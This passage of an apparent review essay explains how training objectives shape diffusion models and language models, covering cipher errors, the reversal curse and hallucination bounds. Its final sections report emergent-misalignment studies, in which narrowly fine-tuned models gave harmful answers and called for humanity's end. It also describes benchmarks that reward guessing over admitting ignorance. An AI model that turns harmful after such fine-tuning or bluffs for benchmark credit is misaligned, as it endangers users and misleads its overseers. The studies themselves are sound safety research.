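| CelebA (faces) | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

CIFAR-10 and CelebA provide the strongest evidence. On FashionMNIST, a copied training image matches the U-Net's image fairly well, so 0.93 is weaker evidence there. The figures also depend on the number of steps used to generate an image, which was 150 for these networks. With 20 steps, the ResNet's match on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.90 and the U-Net's to 0.82, and Kamb and Ganguli have no explanation for the difference.

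The U-Net's result on CelebA comes from the version of the formula that keeps each patch in its original position. The version with both constraints reached only 0.85. Eyes and mouths appear in nearly the same place in every CelebA picture, and a U-Net can infer positions from the image's distant borders. Kamb and Ganguli think it learned to do this for faces but not for the other datasets.

They also changed the padding. If a network pads by wrapping the image around instead of adding zeros, no patch contains information about its position. On MNIST, both the formula and the ResNet then produced textures more often than recognisable digits. The formula's match with the ResNet fell to 0.77, but the copying score's match was only 0.15.

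Many image generators also have attention layers, which connect distant parts of a picture, so the assumption of a local view no longer holds. For a publicly available U-Net with attention, trained on CIFAR-10, the formula still reached a median *r*² of about 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the copying score. In the largest group of pictures, the network seemed to turn the formula's patchwork into a coherent object, often against a smoother background. Kamb and Ganguli do not offer a theory of what attention adds, leaving that for future work.

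### What the calculation needs

The formula needs the whole training set. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each class, each with 1,024 pixels, so to generate a picture from one class, the program has to compare the surroundings of every pixel with about five million patches (ignoring image borders) at every step. Neogi and Iqbal (2026), in *Information spreading in diffusion models from effective field theory*, want a theory in which the data appear only through a few numbers. They argue that early in the process, and over long distances, locality and symmetry reduce the score to a simple equation for spreading. The equation predicts how quickly distant pixels come to carry information about each other, but it does not predict individual pictures. Its predictions agreed with small networks trained on an artificial grid and on MNIST.

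The formula also needs a patch size for each step, although Kamb and Ganguli describe this schedule as a single setting. To find the sizes, they ran each trained network on separate noise samples, compared its estimates with the formula's for a range of patch sizes, and kept the size that typically matched best at each step. The patches shrank from a large part of the picture at the start to 3 × 3 pixels at the end. They report having "no a-priori method" for predicting these sizes. *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (2026), which fits several such formulas into one framework, also treats the schedule as a tuned setting.

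In the notation *f* = *A*(*S*), the calculation uses the dataset *S*, two properties of the algorithm *A* and a few measurements of the trained model *f*. It therefore goes beyond Molnar's definition, which excludes knowledge of the data. Its use of the data is only a minor objection, because the least-squares prediction at *x* = 10 also depends on the data. From the algorithm alone, one can predict only the general form of the images, which are patchworks that look right locally but occasionally have extra limbs.

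The use of *f* matters more, since nobody could have made these exact predictions before training. But the calibration can't account for much of the match, because the schedule has only 20 patch sizes, one for each step of the formula, while a single 32 × 32-pixel colour picture contains 3,072 numbers. For the network with attention, Kamb and Ganguli reused the schedule from the CIFAR-10 ResNet, so they didn't fit that prediction to the network under test.

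*An analytic theory of convolutional neural network inverse problems solvers* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2026) extended the formula to networks that repair images, for example by removing blur or filling in missing areas. A U-Net, a ResNet and a network that works on separate patches all converged to nearly the same solution, which was close to the formula. The typical difference was at most about 6% of the brightness range. The match was best for the kinds of patches common in the training images.

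### Locality from the architecture or from the data

A U-Net can use information from the whole image, so its architecture doesn't force it to rely on small patches. In *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025) argue that it relies on them because of correlations between pixels in the training images. They point out that transformers also generate new images, although their architecture doesn't restrict them to small patches.

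Their argument starts from the Wiener filter, the best way to remove noise with a linear function. It splits the image into principal components, which are patterns of pixels that vary together across the training set. It then multiplies each component by

*v* / (*v* + σ²)

where *v* is the variance of the component in the data and σ² is the variance of the noise. Ridge regression shrinks its weights by the same kind of factor.

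For example, two neighbouring pixels might each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9. When the noise variance is 1, the filter estimates the first pixel as 0.37 times its own noisy value plus 0.28 times its neighbour's. When the noise variance is 0.01, these weights are 0.95 and 0.04. If the pixels were uncorrelated, the neighbour's weight would be zero. The filter therefore relies on a smaller area as the noise decreases, even though the filter contains no convolution, much like the schedule that Kamb and Ganguli measured.

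Lukoianov and colleagues found the same dependence on data in trained networks. On CIFAR-10, each output pixel depended mainly on its surroundings. On aligned photographs of faces, a pixel in one eye also depended on the other eye. They then made networks depend on distant pixels, in patterns they chose, by editing the training images too slightly for a person to see. This experiment is the best evidence for their view because it changed the data but not the architecture.

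When they used the correlations to choose the pixels in each patch, Kamb and Ganguli's formula matched a trained U-Net better than any other formula they tested. This version also needs no calibration on a trained network. More surprisingly, the plain Wiener filter did better than all the earlier formulas that modify the copying score. But pixel-by-pixel comparisons tend to favour blurry pictures with the right broad shapes, and the filter can't account for fine detail. *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity* (Levine and Weiss, 2026) shows that a linear denoiser can only generate pictures from a Gaussian distribution with the mean and covariance of the data. Two datasets with the same mean and covariance would therefore lead to the same pictures, even if the datasets looked very different.

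Levine and Weiss also tested how the architecture affects the images by training several versions of a U-Net on the same 1,000 faces from CelebA and giving them the same noise. The standard version, which halves the resolution three times, produced new and fairly realistic faces. A version that halves it four times mostly copied training images, and one that halves it twice produced distorted faces. Two other versions had the same maximum window as the standard one. The one with fewer channels produced blurry faces, and the one that wrapped the image around its edges placed facial features without regard to where they belong.

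The data were identical in every run, so data statistics alone can't explain the differences. The size of the window can't explain them either. But copying is unusually easy with only 1,000 images, and the differences might be smaller with more data.

### Agreement between networks

*The Emergence of Reproducibility and Consistency in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) found that different architectures often generate nearly identical images from the same noise. This is expected if the models have memorised their training set, because they all approximate the same copying score. But the paper also found the same similarity among models that generate new images.

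Kadkhodaie, Guth and colleagues (*Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, 2023) trained pairs of networks on sets of photographs with no image in common. Each network copied its training images when the sets were small, but when the sets were large enough, both networks generated almost the same new image from the same noise. The result then depended little on which photographs were in the set.

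They explain the agreement by how the networks remove noise. A network in effect breaks each image into wave-like patterns that follow its contours, and shrinks the weak ones. The networks used such patterns even on artificial images for which other patterns would have worked better, so the bias must come at least partly from the networks.

The covariance of the data may account for some of the agreement too. The Kempner Institute's *The Hidden Linear Structure in Diffusion Models* describes a linear approximation in which the strength of a feature in the final image depends on how well the starting noise lines up with that feature, multiplied by an amplification factor. Two large samples of similar photographs have nearly the same covariance, so networks trained on them would amplify nearly the same features. This would explain similar layouts and colours better than similar details.

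### Training time

Even a network that can represent the copying score may not have trained long enough to learn it. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire and colleagues (2025) found that a model begins to generate good images after a training time that hardly depends on the number of training images, and begins to copy those images later, after a time that grows in proportion to their number. If copying starts after 10,000 steps with 1,000 images, it should start after about a million steps with 100,000. An engineer who stops training between these two points gets a model that generates good new images.

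This is consistent with spectral bias, because the copying score changes abruptly between one training image and the next, especially when there is little noise. Kamb and Ganguli's formula includes neither the optimiser nor the length of training. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) treats explanations based on the architecture and those based on the optimiser as complementary.

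How much architecture, data and training time each matter therefore depends on the network. The small ResNet can't learn the copying score however long it trains, because no output pixel can depend on the whole picture at any one step. A U-Net with a wide enough window can learn to copy, and whether it does depends largely on its size, the number of training images and the length of the run. In both networks, correlations in the data influence how much of the available window each pixel uses. To predict whether a new generator will copy its training images, an engineer would need to know all of these things, not only that the network is convolutional.

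## What next-word training predicts about language models

A language model also learns to match a probability distribution, in its case over the next token of a text. Its longest stage of training is pretraining, in which it reads a large collection of mostly internet text. The algorithm minimises

*L*(θ) = average over all positions of −log *p*(next token | earlier tokens; θ)

If the model gives the actual next token a probability of 0.5, the loss at that position is 0.69, and if it gives a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.61. Suppose a sentence opening is followed by "yes" in 70% of its occurrences and by "no" in the rest. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61, while one that gives it 0.99 has an average loss of 1.39. The objective therefore rewards probabilities that match frequencies in the text, and it has no term for whether a statement is true.

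In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) proposed deriving a language model's weaknesses from next-word training before testing any model. They ask what problem the model is trained to solve, given the task, the data and the architecture, and where a good solution to that problem would do badly on other tasks. Biologists reason in a similar way about Clark's nutcracker, a bird that stores thousands of seeds a year and does better on tests of spatial memory than related birds that store fewer. The predictions concern which of two equally complex tasks will be harder for a language model, and they don't imply that it can't do either.

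### Probable and improbable answers

A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "stay" becomes "fgnl". Each coded message has exactly one correct decoding, so it should not matter how common the decoded words are. McCoy and colleagues predicted that it would matter to a language model. By Bayes' rule, the most probable output for a given input is the one that maximises

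*P*(input | output) × *P*(output)

If the model had learned the cipher perfectly, the first factor would be zero for every wrong decoding and the second would have no effect. But a network trained on a finite amount of text learns the cipher only approximately. Suppose it makes the coded message 100 times as likely under the correct decoding as under some similar phrase. If the two are equally common in ordinary text, the correct decoding comes out 100 times as probable as the other phrase. If the other phrase is 1,000 times as common, it comes out ten times as probable as the correct decoding.

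To test this, McCoy and colleagues used 100 sentences from a news site as high-probability answers. They replaced some of the words with improbable ones of the same length to make medium-probability answers, then shuffled the words of those sentences to make low-probability ones. GPT-4 decoded the probable sentences far more accurately than the improbable ones, and the same was true when it reversed lists of words. Its mistakes could be very fluent. When given "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" encoded with a shift of 12, it returned "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

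They also predicted that the probability of the input would matter less. It affects how much relevant text the model has seen, but it doesn't help the model choose between candidate answers. When GPT-4 encoded sentences in rot-13, its accuracy was 21% for probable sentences and 11% for improbable ones, and GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference. Accuracy was low throughout, which left little room for a large gap. The frequency of the task mattered too. Rot-13 is about 60 times as common on the internet as a shift of two, and both models decoded it much better. The journal version of the study, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), extended the tests to Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0 and reached the same conclusions.

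The probability of the answer still affects accuracy when a model works through a shift cipher letter by letter. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, tested this with seven-letter strings that all consisted of two tokens. GPT-4 was nearly perfect on the same task with numbers in place of letters, so it could do the necessary arithmetic. With letters, its accuracy averaged 32% and depended heavily on how probable the answer was. Accuracy also jumped at a shift of 13, which is the most common shift online, even though it takes the most steps when the model can count in either direction.

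Reasoning models are trained further with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for solving problems through a long chain of thought. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated the tests on o1-preview, OpenAI's first such model. It far outperformed earlier models on many tasks, but it still did better when the correct answer was probable than when it was improbable.

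| Task | Model | Probable answers | Improbable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | GPT-4 | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | GPT-4 | 97% | 53% |
| Decoding letter by letter | GPT-4 | 70% | 26% |
| Decoding a shift cipher | o1-preview | 92% | 47% |
| Decoding a shift of 3 | GPT-4o | 100% | 28% |
| Decoding a shift of 9 | GPT-4o | 68% | 32% |

The studies used different texts, so only the two figures within a row are comparable.

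The results for o1-preview also show that the effect of task frequency can be hard to see from a stronger model's accuracy. The model was 100% accurate on acronyms made from the first letters of words, which are common, and 99.9% accurate on the rarer kind made from second letters, but it used far more tokens on the rarer kind. On a harder sorting task, where all the words began with the letter *i*, it was substantially better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse order.

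The figures for GPT-4o come from *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (Musawi and Lu, 2025), which compared English words with random nonsense words, using 25 texts of each kind. Musawi and Lu attribute the difference to contamination, meaning that the model may have memorised the coded forms of common words from its training text. That is plausible for a shift of 3, which appears in many tutorials, but less plausible for a shift of 9, where the gap was smaller but still large. Both explanations may be partly right, since a model is also more likely to have seen the coded forms of common words.

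None of these models is newer than 2024. *CipherBank* (2025) found that on harder ciphers, chat models tended to write coherent but wrong text, while the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 often came close to the right answer without reaching it. That fits the prediction but doesn't isolate the effect of probability. There seem to be no direct tests on the leading models of 2025 and 2026. Those models may well decode simple ciphers almost perfectly, so a useful test would have to count the tokens the models use or set much harder tasks. A model that can run code could avoid the problem by writing a short program to decode the text.

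### Facts learned in one direction

*The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, September 2023) reported that a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't answer questions that require "B is A". The training objective suggests why. As *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains, a model that reads from left to right learns from such a sentence to predict B after A. Answering the reverse question requires predicting A after B, which the sentence didn't train it to do.

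However, the training objective alone does not determine whether a model trained on "A is B" will also learn "B is A". Berglund and colleagues point out that writers often state the same fact in both orders. A model that had learned this pattern would give "B is A" a higher probability after training on "A is B", which would lower its loss on new text. The argument therefore needs an account of how gradient descent changes the parameters.

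Suppose a model stores a separate column of scores for each name it can read, with one score for each name it might predict next. Training on "A is B" raises B's score in A's column and lowers the other scores in that column. The gradient for B's column is zero, so its scores don't change. If they started at zero, the model will still give every name the same probability after B, however long it trains on "A is B".

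Zhu and colleagues (2024) analysed the training dynamics of simplified models, including a one-layer transformer, and found the same asymmetry: strengthening the weights from A to B does not by itself strengthen those from B to A. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) derives this asymmetry from the maximum-margin solution, which gradient descent approaches on separable data. If the training set of a simplified transformer contains only forward facts and this solution is unique, the correct answer to a reverse question scores no higher than any wrong one. In a full-sized network, names share many parameters, so training on A could change what the model predicts after B, but experiments are needed to show whether the change is useful.

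Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained the finished model a little further) on invented facts about fictitious people. One set of 30 facts put the description before the name, as in "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 paraphrases of each. The largest model gave the right name for 96.7% of questions that contained the description, but the right description for only 0.1% of questions that contained the name. For facts with the name first, accuracy was 50% in the trained direction and zero in the other. Adding other facts in both orders did not help, and neither did a much larger dataset.

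Given a description, the model also assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the training set. This is stronger evidence for the theory than low accuracy, because a model could learn something about the reverse direction and still answer wrongly.

The evidence from real facts is weaker. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. The second test used only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the first direction, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order occurred in the training text. GPT-4 might also have declined some questions to protect privacy, although Llama models that weren't trained to do so showed the same imbalance.

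Changing the objective is a more direct test of the explanation. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model that learns to fill in blanks using text on both sides, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored zero. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once with the word order reversed but names left intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computation. Golovneva and colleagues explain that training on the whole internet isn't enough because a few things are mentioned constantly and most hardly ever, so many facts appear in only one order.

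These models have not necessarily learned that facts are reversible. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compared two such training methods on four benchmarks. Accuracy improved only when training explicitly made the model predict A, which in effect supplied the missing half of the data. The model's internal representations looked more like two separate entries than one fact usable in both directions.

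Berglund and colleagues note that even an ordinary model can easily reverse a fact that appears in its prompt. A current system that searches the web can therefore answer many reverse questions by finding the relevant sentence. A reasoning model might list likely celebrities and recall each one's mother until it finds a match. In either case, a correct answer doesn't show that the model's parameters hold the fact in both directions, so a test of a 2026 model would have to switch off search and limit the chain of thought.

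### Why a calibrated model states falsehoods

A hallucination is a plausible false statement by a language model. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala proved that a model that predicts text well will sometimes hallucinate, even if its training data contain no errors. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues generalised the result by linking it to a classification problem.

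The link works as follows. Let *V* be the set of valid statements, *E* the set of plausible false ones, and |*V*| and |*E*| their sizes. Mix statements from the training text with an equal number of random draws from *E*, and use the language model to tell them apart by accepting every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/|*E*|. Then

share of false output ≥ 2 × (classification error) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

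Here δ measures miscalibration, the difference between the total probability the model gives to accepted statements and their share of the training text.

The proof bounds how often the model produces false statements. If the classifier accepts a fraction *a* of the false statements, the model produces them at least a fraction *a* of the time, because each accepted statement has a probability of more than 1/|*E*|. If the classifier rejects a fraction *r* of the training text, the model places at least *r* − δ of its probability on rejected statements. Valid statements account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of this, because each rejected statement has a probability of 1/|*E*| or less, and the rest falls on false statements. Adding the two parts shows that the model produces false statements at least *a* + *r* − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ of the time, where *a* + *r* is twice the classification error.

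Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the accepted statements make up 80% of the training text but the model gives them only 70% of its probability, scaling up their probabilities would lower the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the loss under this scaling, so δ is zero when the loss is at a minimum, for any model flexible enough to make the adjustment.

The classification error is large for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, nothing distinguishes the true date from the 364 false ones. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often such cases arise using a method developed by Alan Turing. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern a person whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that the remaining text doesn't mention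 that person's birthday. So about 20% of new birthday statements will concern people whose birthdays aren't in the training text.

For facts of this kind, with *N* training examples and a share *s* that occur once, they prove that with a probability of at least 99%

share of false output ≥ *s* − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where |*E*| is now the number of wrong answers per question. With *s* = 0.2, 364 wrong dates, 100 million birthday statements and perfect calibration, the bound is about 18%. They also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate in this case would be at most 20.1%, so the bound is close to the best possible. With only a million statements it falls to 7.7%, and with ten thousand it says nothing. The percentages apply to questions about people in the proportions in which the training text mentions them. The errors fall almost entirely on obscure people, since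 a model will have seen Einstein's birthday many times.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship between hallucination and the share of facts seen once, using artificial data for which they knew every true fact. According to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), hallucination changed with that share as the theory predicts. No comparable test exists for commercial models, because outsiders can't count how often each fact occurs in their training data, so the only evidence is from examples. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

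### Ways around the bound

The bound does not make hallucination inevitable. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is a poor model of text and badly calibrated, so δ is large. But miscalibration doesn't guarantee fewer errors. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) studied training methods that protect privacy by limiting the influence of any single example. On artificial data, the miscalibration these methods caused led to more hallucination.

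Developers change the objective after pretraining, partly to get models to answer "I don't know" when their confidence is low. The GPT-4 base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and reinforcement learning made it less so. The theorem therefore no longer sets a minimum error rate for the finished product. Kalai and colleagues think hallucination persists because of how developers score their models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores higher on average by guessing, even at 10% confidence. They suggest stating a penalty in the instructions. If a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one earns one, guessing raises the expected score only above 90% confidence. This part of their argument is about incentives and doesn't follow from the next-word objective.

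More data might reduce hallucination if it repeated the facts that had appeared only once, but it also adds new rare facts. *Innovation* (2026) notes that one form of Kalai and Vempala's bound no longer sets a minimum hallucination rate once the corpus is large enough. This might suggest that collecting more text could eliminate hallucination. The paper derives further lower bounds to complement theirs.

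The link to classification also covers errors that arise because a model can't represent the right rule, and reasoning helps with these. For example, an old-fashioned trigram model predicts each word from the previous two, so after "out of" it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". If both are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time. DeepSeek-V3 similarly miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and counted correctly. But reasoning can't supply a birthday that the training text never mentioned. At best it can help the model detect that it lacks the date, or look it up.

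### Which came first, the theory or the finding

McCoy and colleagues predicted the effect of output probability, and the weaker effect of input probability, from the pretraining objective before designing experiments to look for them. They were less sure what to expect from o1, because its extra training might have removed the effect of output probability, and they had no way to calculate how much would remain. They could predict from the pretraining objective which answers would be harder, but not how much harder.

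Berglund and colleagues came across the reversal curse unexpectedly during other work, and the theorems explaining it came later. The explanation could still have proved wrong, for instance if models trained to predict in both directions had done no better.

Hallucination was also a familiar problem before Kalai and Vempala explained it. They introduced a quantity that nobody had had reason to measure, the share of facts that occur only once in the training data. A developer with access to that data could count such facts before pretraining and estimate how often the base model will be wrong about birthdays.

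## How fine-tuning on narrow data changes behaviour elsewhere

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a language model on a much smaller dataset, often a few thousand examples of one task. The examples show what the model should do on that task but not on other prompts. Many different models would fit the examples equally well, much as different curves can pass through the same three points. The model's behaviour elsewhere therefore depends on the inductive bias of fine-tuning.

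### Insecure code and harmful answers

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what to do when bored or how to make money quickly. Some answers recommended violence or dangerous acts, and some called for the end of humanity. A second language model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

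On eight questions, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave none. But Betley and colleagues had picked those questions because they produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions they had registered in advance, the rate was 6%, as *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out. The 6% figure is the better estimate of how often the effect appears, though it is still high for a model fine-tuned only on code.

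In control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. The effect therefore depended on the model giving insecure code to someone who had not asked for it.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that Betley and colleagues found the effect by accident. Experts in a pre-registered survey also failed to predict it. Researchers tend to run such surveys when they already have a surprising result, so this one probably overstates how often experts are wrong about fine-tuning in general. Still, the experts knew the objective, the usual optimisers and the kind of data. They could not tell from these whether a model trained to write insecure code would learn only to do that or would learn to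 do harm more generally, because they did not know the inductive bias of this procedure.

### Fine-tuning as a small change to a trained model

Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained parameters θ₀ and usually changes them only a little. If the change is small enough, the model behaves approximately like the linearised network of the kernel theory, but linearised around the pretrained parameters instead of random ones. A training step on one prompt then changes the output on another in proportion to the neural tangent kernel between them. Malladi and colleagues (2023), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested this approximation on 14 language tasks. The approximation often described fine-tuning well when they phrased the task as filling in a missing word, which resembles pretraining.

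This kernel depends on everything the model learned in pretraining, so the architecture alone isn't enough to calculate it. If the pretrained model has similar gradients for a request for code and a request for advice, training on one will change its answer to the other. In the notation *f* = *A*(*S*), the pretrained model is part of the fine-tuning algorithm *A*, so fully understanding *A* requires studying a trained model.

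Most of the experiments below also use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which restricts how the parameters can change. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix instead of adjusting each entry separately. For a 5,000 × 5,000 matrix, an adapter of rank 32 has 320,000 adjustable numbers instead of 25 million, and one of rank 1 has 10,000. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner and colleagues (2025) produced the effect with a single rank-1 adapter. They also replaced the insecure code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. With these datasets, 99% of the answers were coherent, compared with 67% with insecure code, and the effect appeared in models with as few as half a billion parameters.

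### Why training finds the general solution

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine, or to give harmful answers in general. Either would fit the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) asked whether the narrow solution exists and, if so, why ordinary fine-tuning doesn't find it.

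To find it, they added a penalty to the training objective:

loss on the harmful data + λ × (average change on prompts from other domains)

The penalty on changes in behaviour used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities of the fine-tuned model and those of the original. The KL divergence between two distributions *p* and *q* is Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*), which is zero only when they are identical. With the penalty, the model learned to give bad medical advice while its answers on other topics stayed aligned. The hypothesis class therefore contains the narrow solution, and ordinary fine-tuning misses it because of a preference bias rather than a restriction bias.

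Soligo and colleagues then compared the two solutions. The general one was more efficient, meaning it reached a lower training loss at the same parameter norm. It was also more stable, since its loss rose less when they perturbed it, and it had more influence on the model's predictions for ordinary pretraining text.

A linear model with two weights shows why efficiency matters. Let *w*₁ be the strength of a tendency to give harmful advice only in medicine, and *w*₂ the strength of a general tendency to give harmful advice. Suppose a medical question has the input (1, 2), so a unit of the general tendency has twice the effect, and the target output is 5. A financial question has the input (0, 2). Gradient descent from zero ends at (1, 2), the solution with the smallest norm, which gives an output of 4 on the financial question even though the training data contained no financial questions.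 The purely narrow solution, (5, 0), is less efficient because its norm is 5 instead of about 2.2. Scaled down to the same norm as (1, 2), it gives an output of only 2.2 on the medical question, and the loss (half the squared error) is 3.8 instead of zero. If the objective also penalises any change on the financial question, (5, 0) becomes the only minimum.

This example assumes that the general tendency has the larger effect, which may not be true of a language model. Where it is true, part of the reason may be that the tendency has a large influence on pretraining text, so pretraining has already given the model an effective way of producing harmful text. The example also cannot be used to compare the stability of the two solutions, because in a linear model the same perturbation raises the loss equally at both. Engineers also usually fine-tune with Adam or AdamW, which do not in general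 find the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm.

Two later experiments suggest that the general solution is hard to avoid. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, including some that repeatedly raise the rate to help training move from one solution to another. They looked for pairs of runs in which one had a better alignment score and an equal or lower training loss. The differences they found shrank as they added evaluation questions, so they had no good evidence of a narrower solution. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) instead constrained some of the model's internal features during fine-tuning. It reports that this worked for one pass through the data, but that misalignment returned with further training even though the constraints were still in place.

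The efficiency account explains why training favours one solution over another once both are known. It can't yet be used to predict which solution will be more efficient. Soligo and colleagues had to train both before they could compare them.

### Learning rate, training length and model size

Schreiber and Goldstein argue that emergent misalignment is mostly a result of training for too long. They repeated the insecure-code experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models from four families, and compared each model with a copy trained on secure code. GPT-4o showed the effect again. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it with both random seeds. Three others, including Llama-3.1-70B, showed it with one seed but not the other, so the result depends partly on chance.

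For the affected open models, checkpoints were tested throughout the single pass through the data, which took about 40 steps. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the insecure-code task by step 8, before any significant misalignment appeared. In five of seven affected runs, stopping early could avoid the misalignment and still keep at least 90% of the task performance. Checkpoints of GPT-4o couldn't be saved, so the learning rate was cut to 3% of the default instead. This removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

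However, a checkpoint counted as "safe" if its difference from the secure-code model was not statistically significant, and such a test can miss a small difference. Zhang and colleagues found that in most of their runs misalignment rose gradually as the training loss fell. Stopping early therefore probably reduces misalignment without eliminating it.

The result also depends on the data. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned on the same benchmark. The effect appeared when the models had made, on average, only 39% of their progress on the task, and no run could avoid it while keeping 90% of the performance. Medical advice is closer than code to the benchmark's questions about harm and safety, so some of the misalignment may reflect the task itself and not generalisation. But Turner and colleagues also used this kind of advice, so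 overtraining can't explain the effect in general.

The evidence on learning rates is also mixed. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) compared several ways of training a student model from a teacher fine-tuned on a narrow task. Its results hardly changed across learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.0003. The evidence supports only the limited claim that, for insecure code, shorter or gentler training reduces misalignment with little downside.

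There is no general model size above which narrow fine-tuning starts to cause misalignment elsewhere. Among models fine-tuned on insecure code, size and misalignment had a correlation of 0.67, and the models that showed misalignment consistently all had more than 200 billion parameters. But Turner and colleagues saw the effect in models with about 500 million parameters when they trained them on bad advice.

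### Predicting which prompts are affected

Li and colleagues can predict much of emergent misalignment from the model before fine-tuning, so they object to treating it as mysterious. As a network reads a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations. Li and colleagues averaged the original model's activations over the prompts in the harmful dataset. They then measured how far the activations for each of 822 other prompts were from this average, fine-tuned the model, and scored its answers to those prompts for harmfulness.

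Prompts closer to the training data led to more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, and was close to zero for the same models before fine-tuning. We would expect this from the kernel view, although similar activations are only a rough substitute for similar gradients.

The correlation probably overstates how well one can predict a single answer. Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time, which removes much of the noise, and they report the layer with the best result, though many other layers also worked. Zhang and colleagues tried to predict scores for individual questions from activations before fine-tuning and explained 20–50% of the variation. They also had to fit their predictor to scores from a fine-tuned model, so their method, unlike the distance, needs at least one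 trial run.

The effects of small changes to a prompt are harder to predict. When Li and colleagues added a few random tokens to the end of a question, the harmfulness of the answers changed considerably, and distance hardly predicted the changes. A direction in activation space predicted them better, but Li and colleagues had fitted it to the fine-tuned model's answers.

A similar effect occurs with harmless data. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, trained four small models on answers that were appropriate in their own setting, such as advice to select farm animals by sex. They then asked the models questions about people, for example in hiring. The share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29–51%. It stayed at 2% or less on the questions of Betley and colleagues, so the change was much narrower than emergent misalignment.

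Bakman and colleagues conclude that it is difficult to predict a model's alignment by inspecting the training data alone. That is true if inspection means checking each example for harmful content, since these examples would pass. But they also found that the original model's activations were very similar for questions about livestock and questions about employees, and that fine-tuning shifted both in similar ways. Someone who compared the two kinds of question beforehand could have seen the risk, but it is difficult to know which comparisons to make.

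### Characters, formats and lengths

Betley and colleagues suggested that the insecure code might teach the model a malicious persona. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) develop this idea in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*. They propose that fine-tuning changes the model's character, meaning a stable tendency that affects its answers on every topic. They trained two models on questions about health, careers and car maintenance. One version of the data had merely incorrect answers, and another had answers written by a model instructed to be evil.

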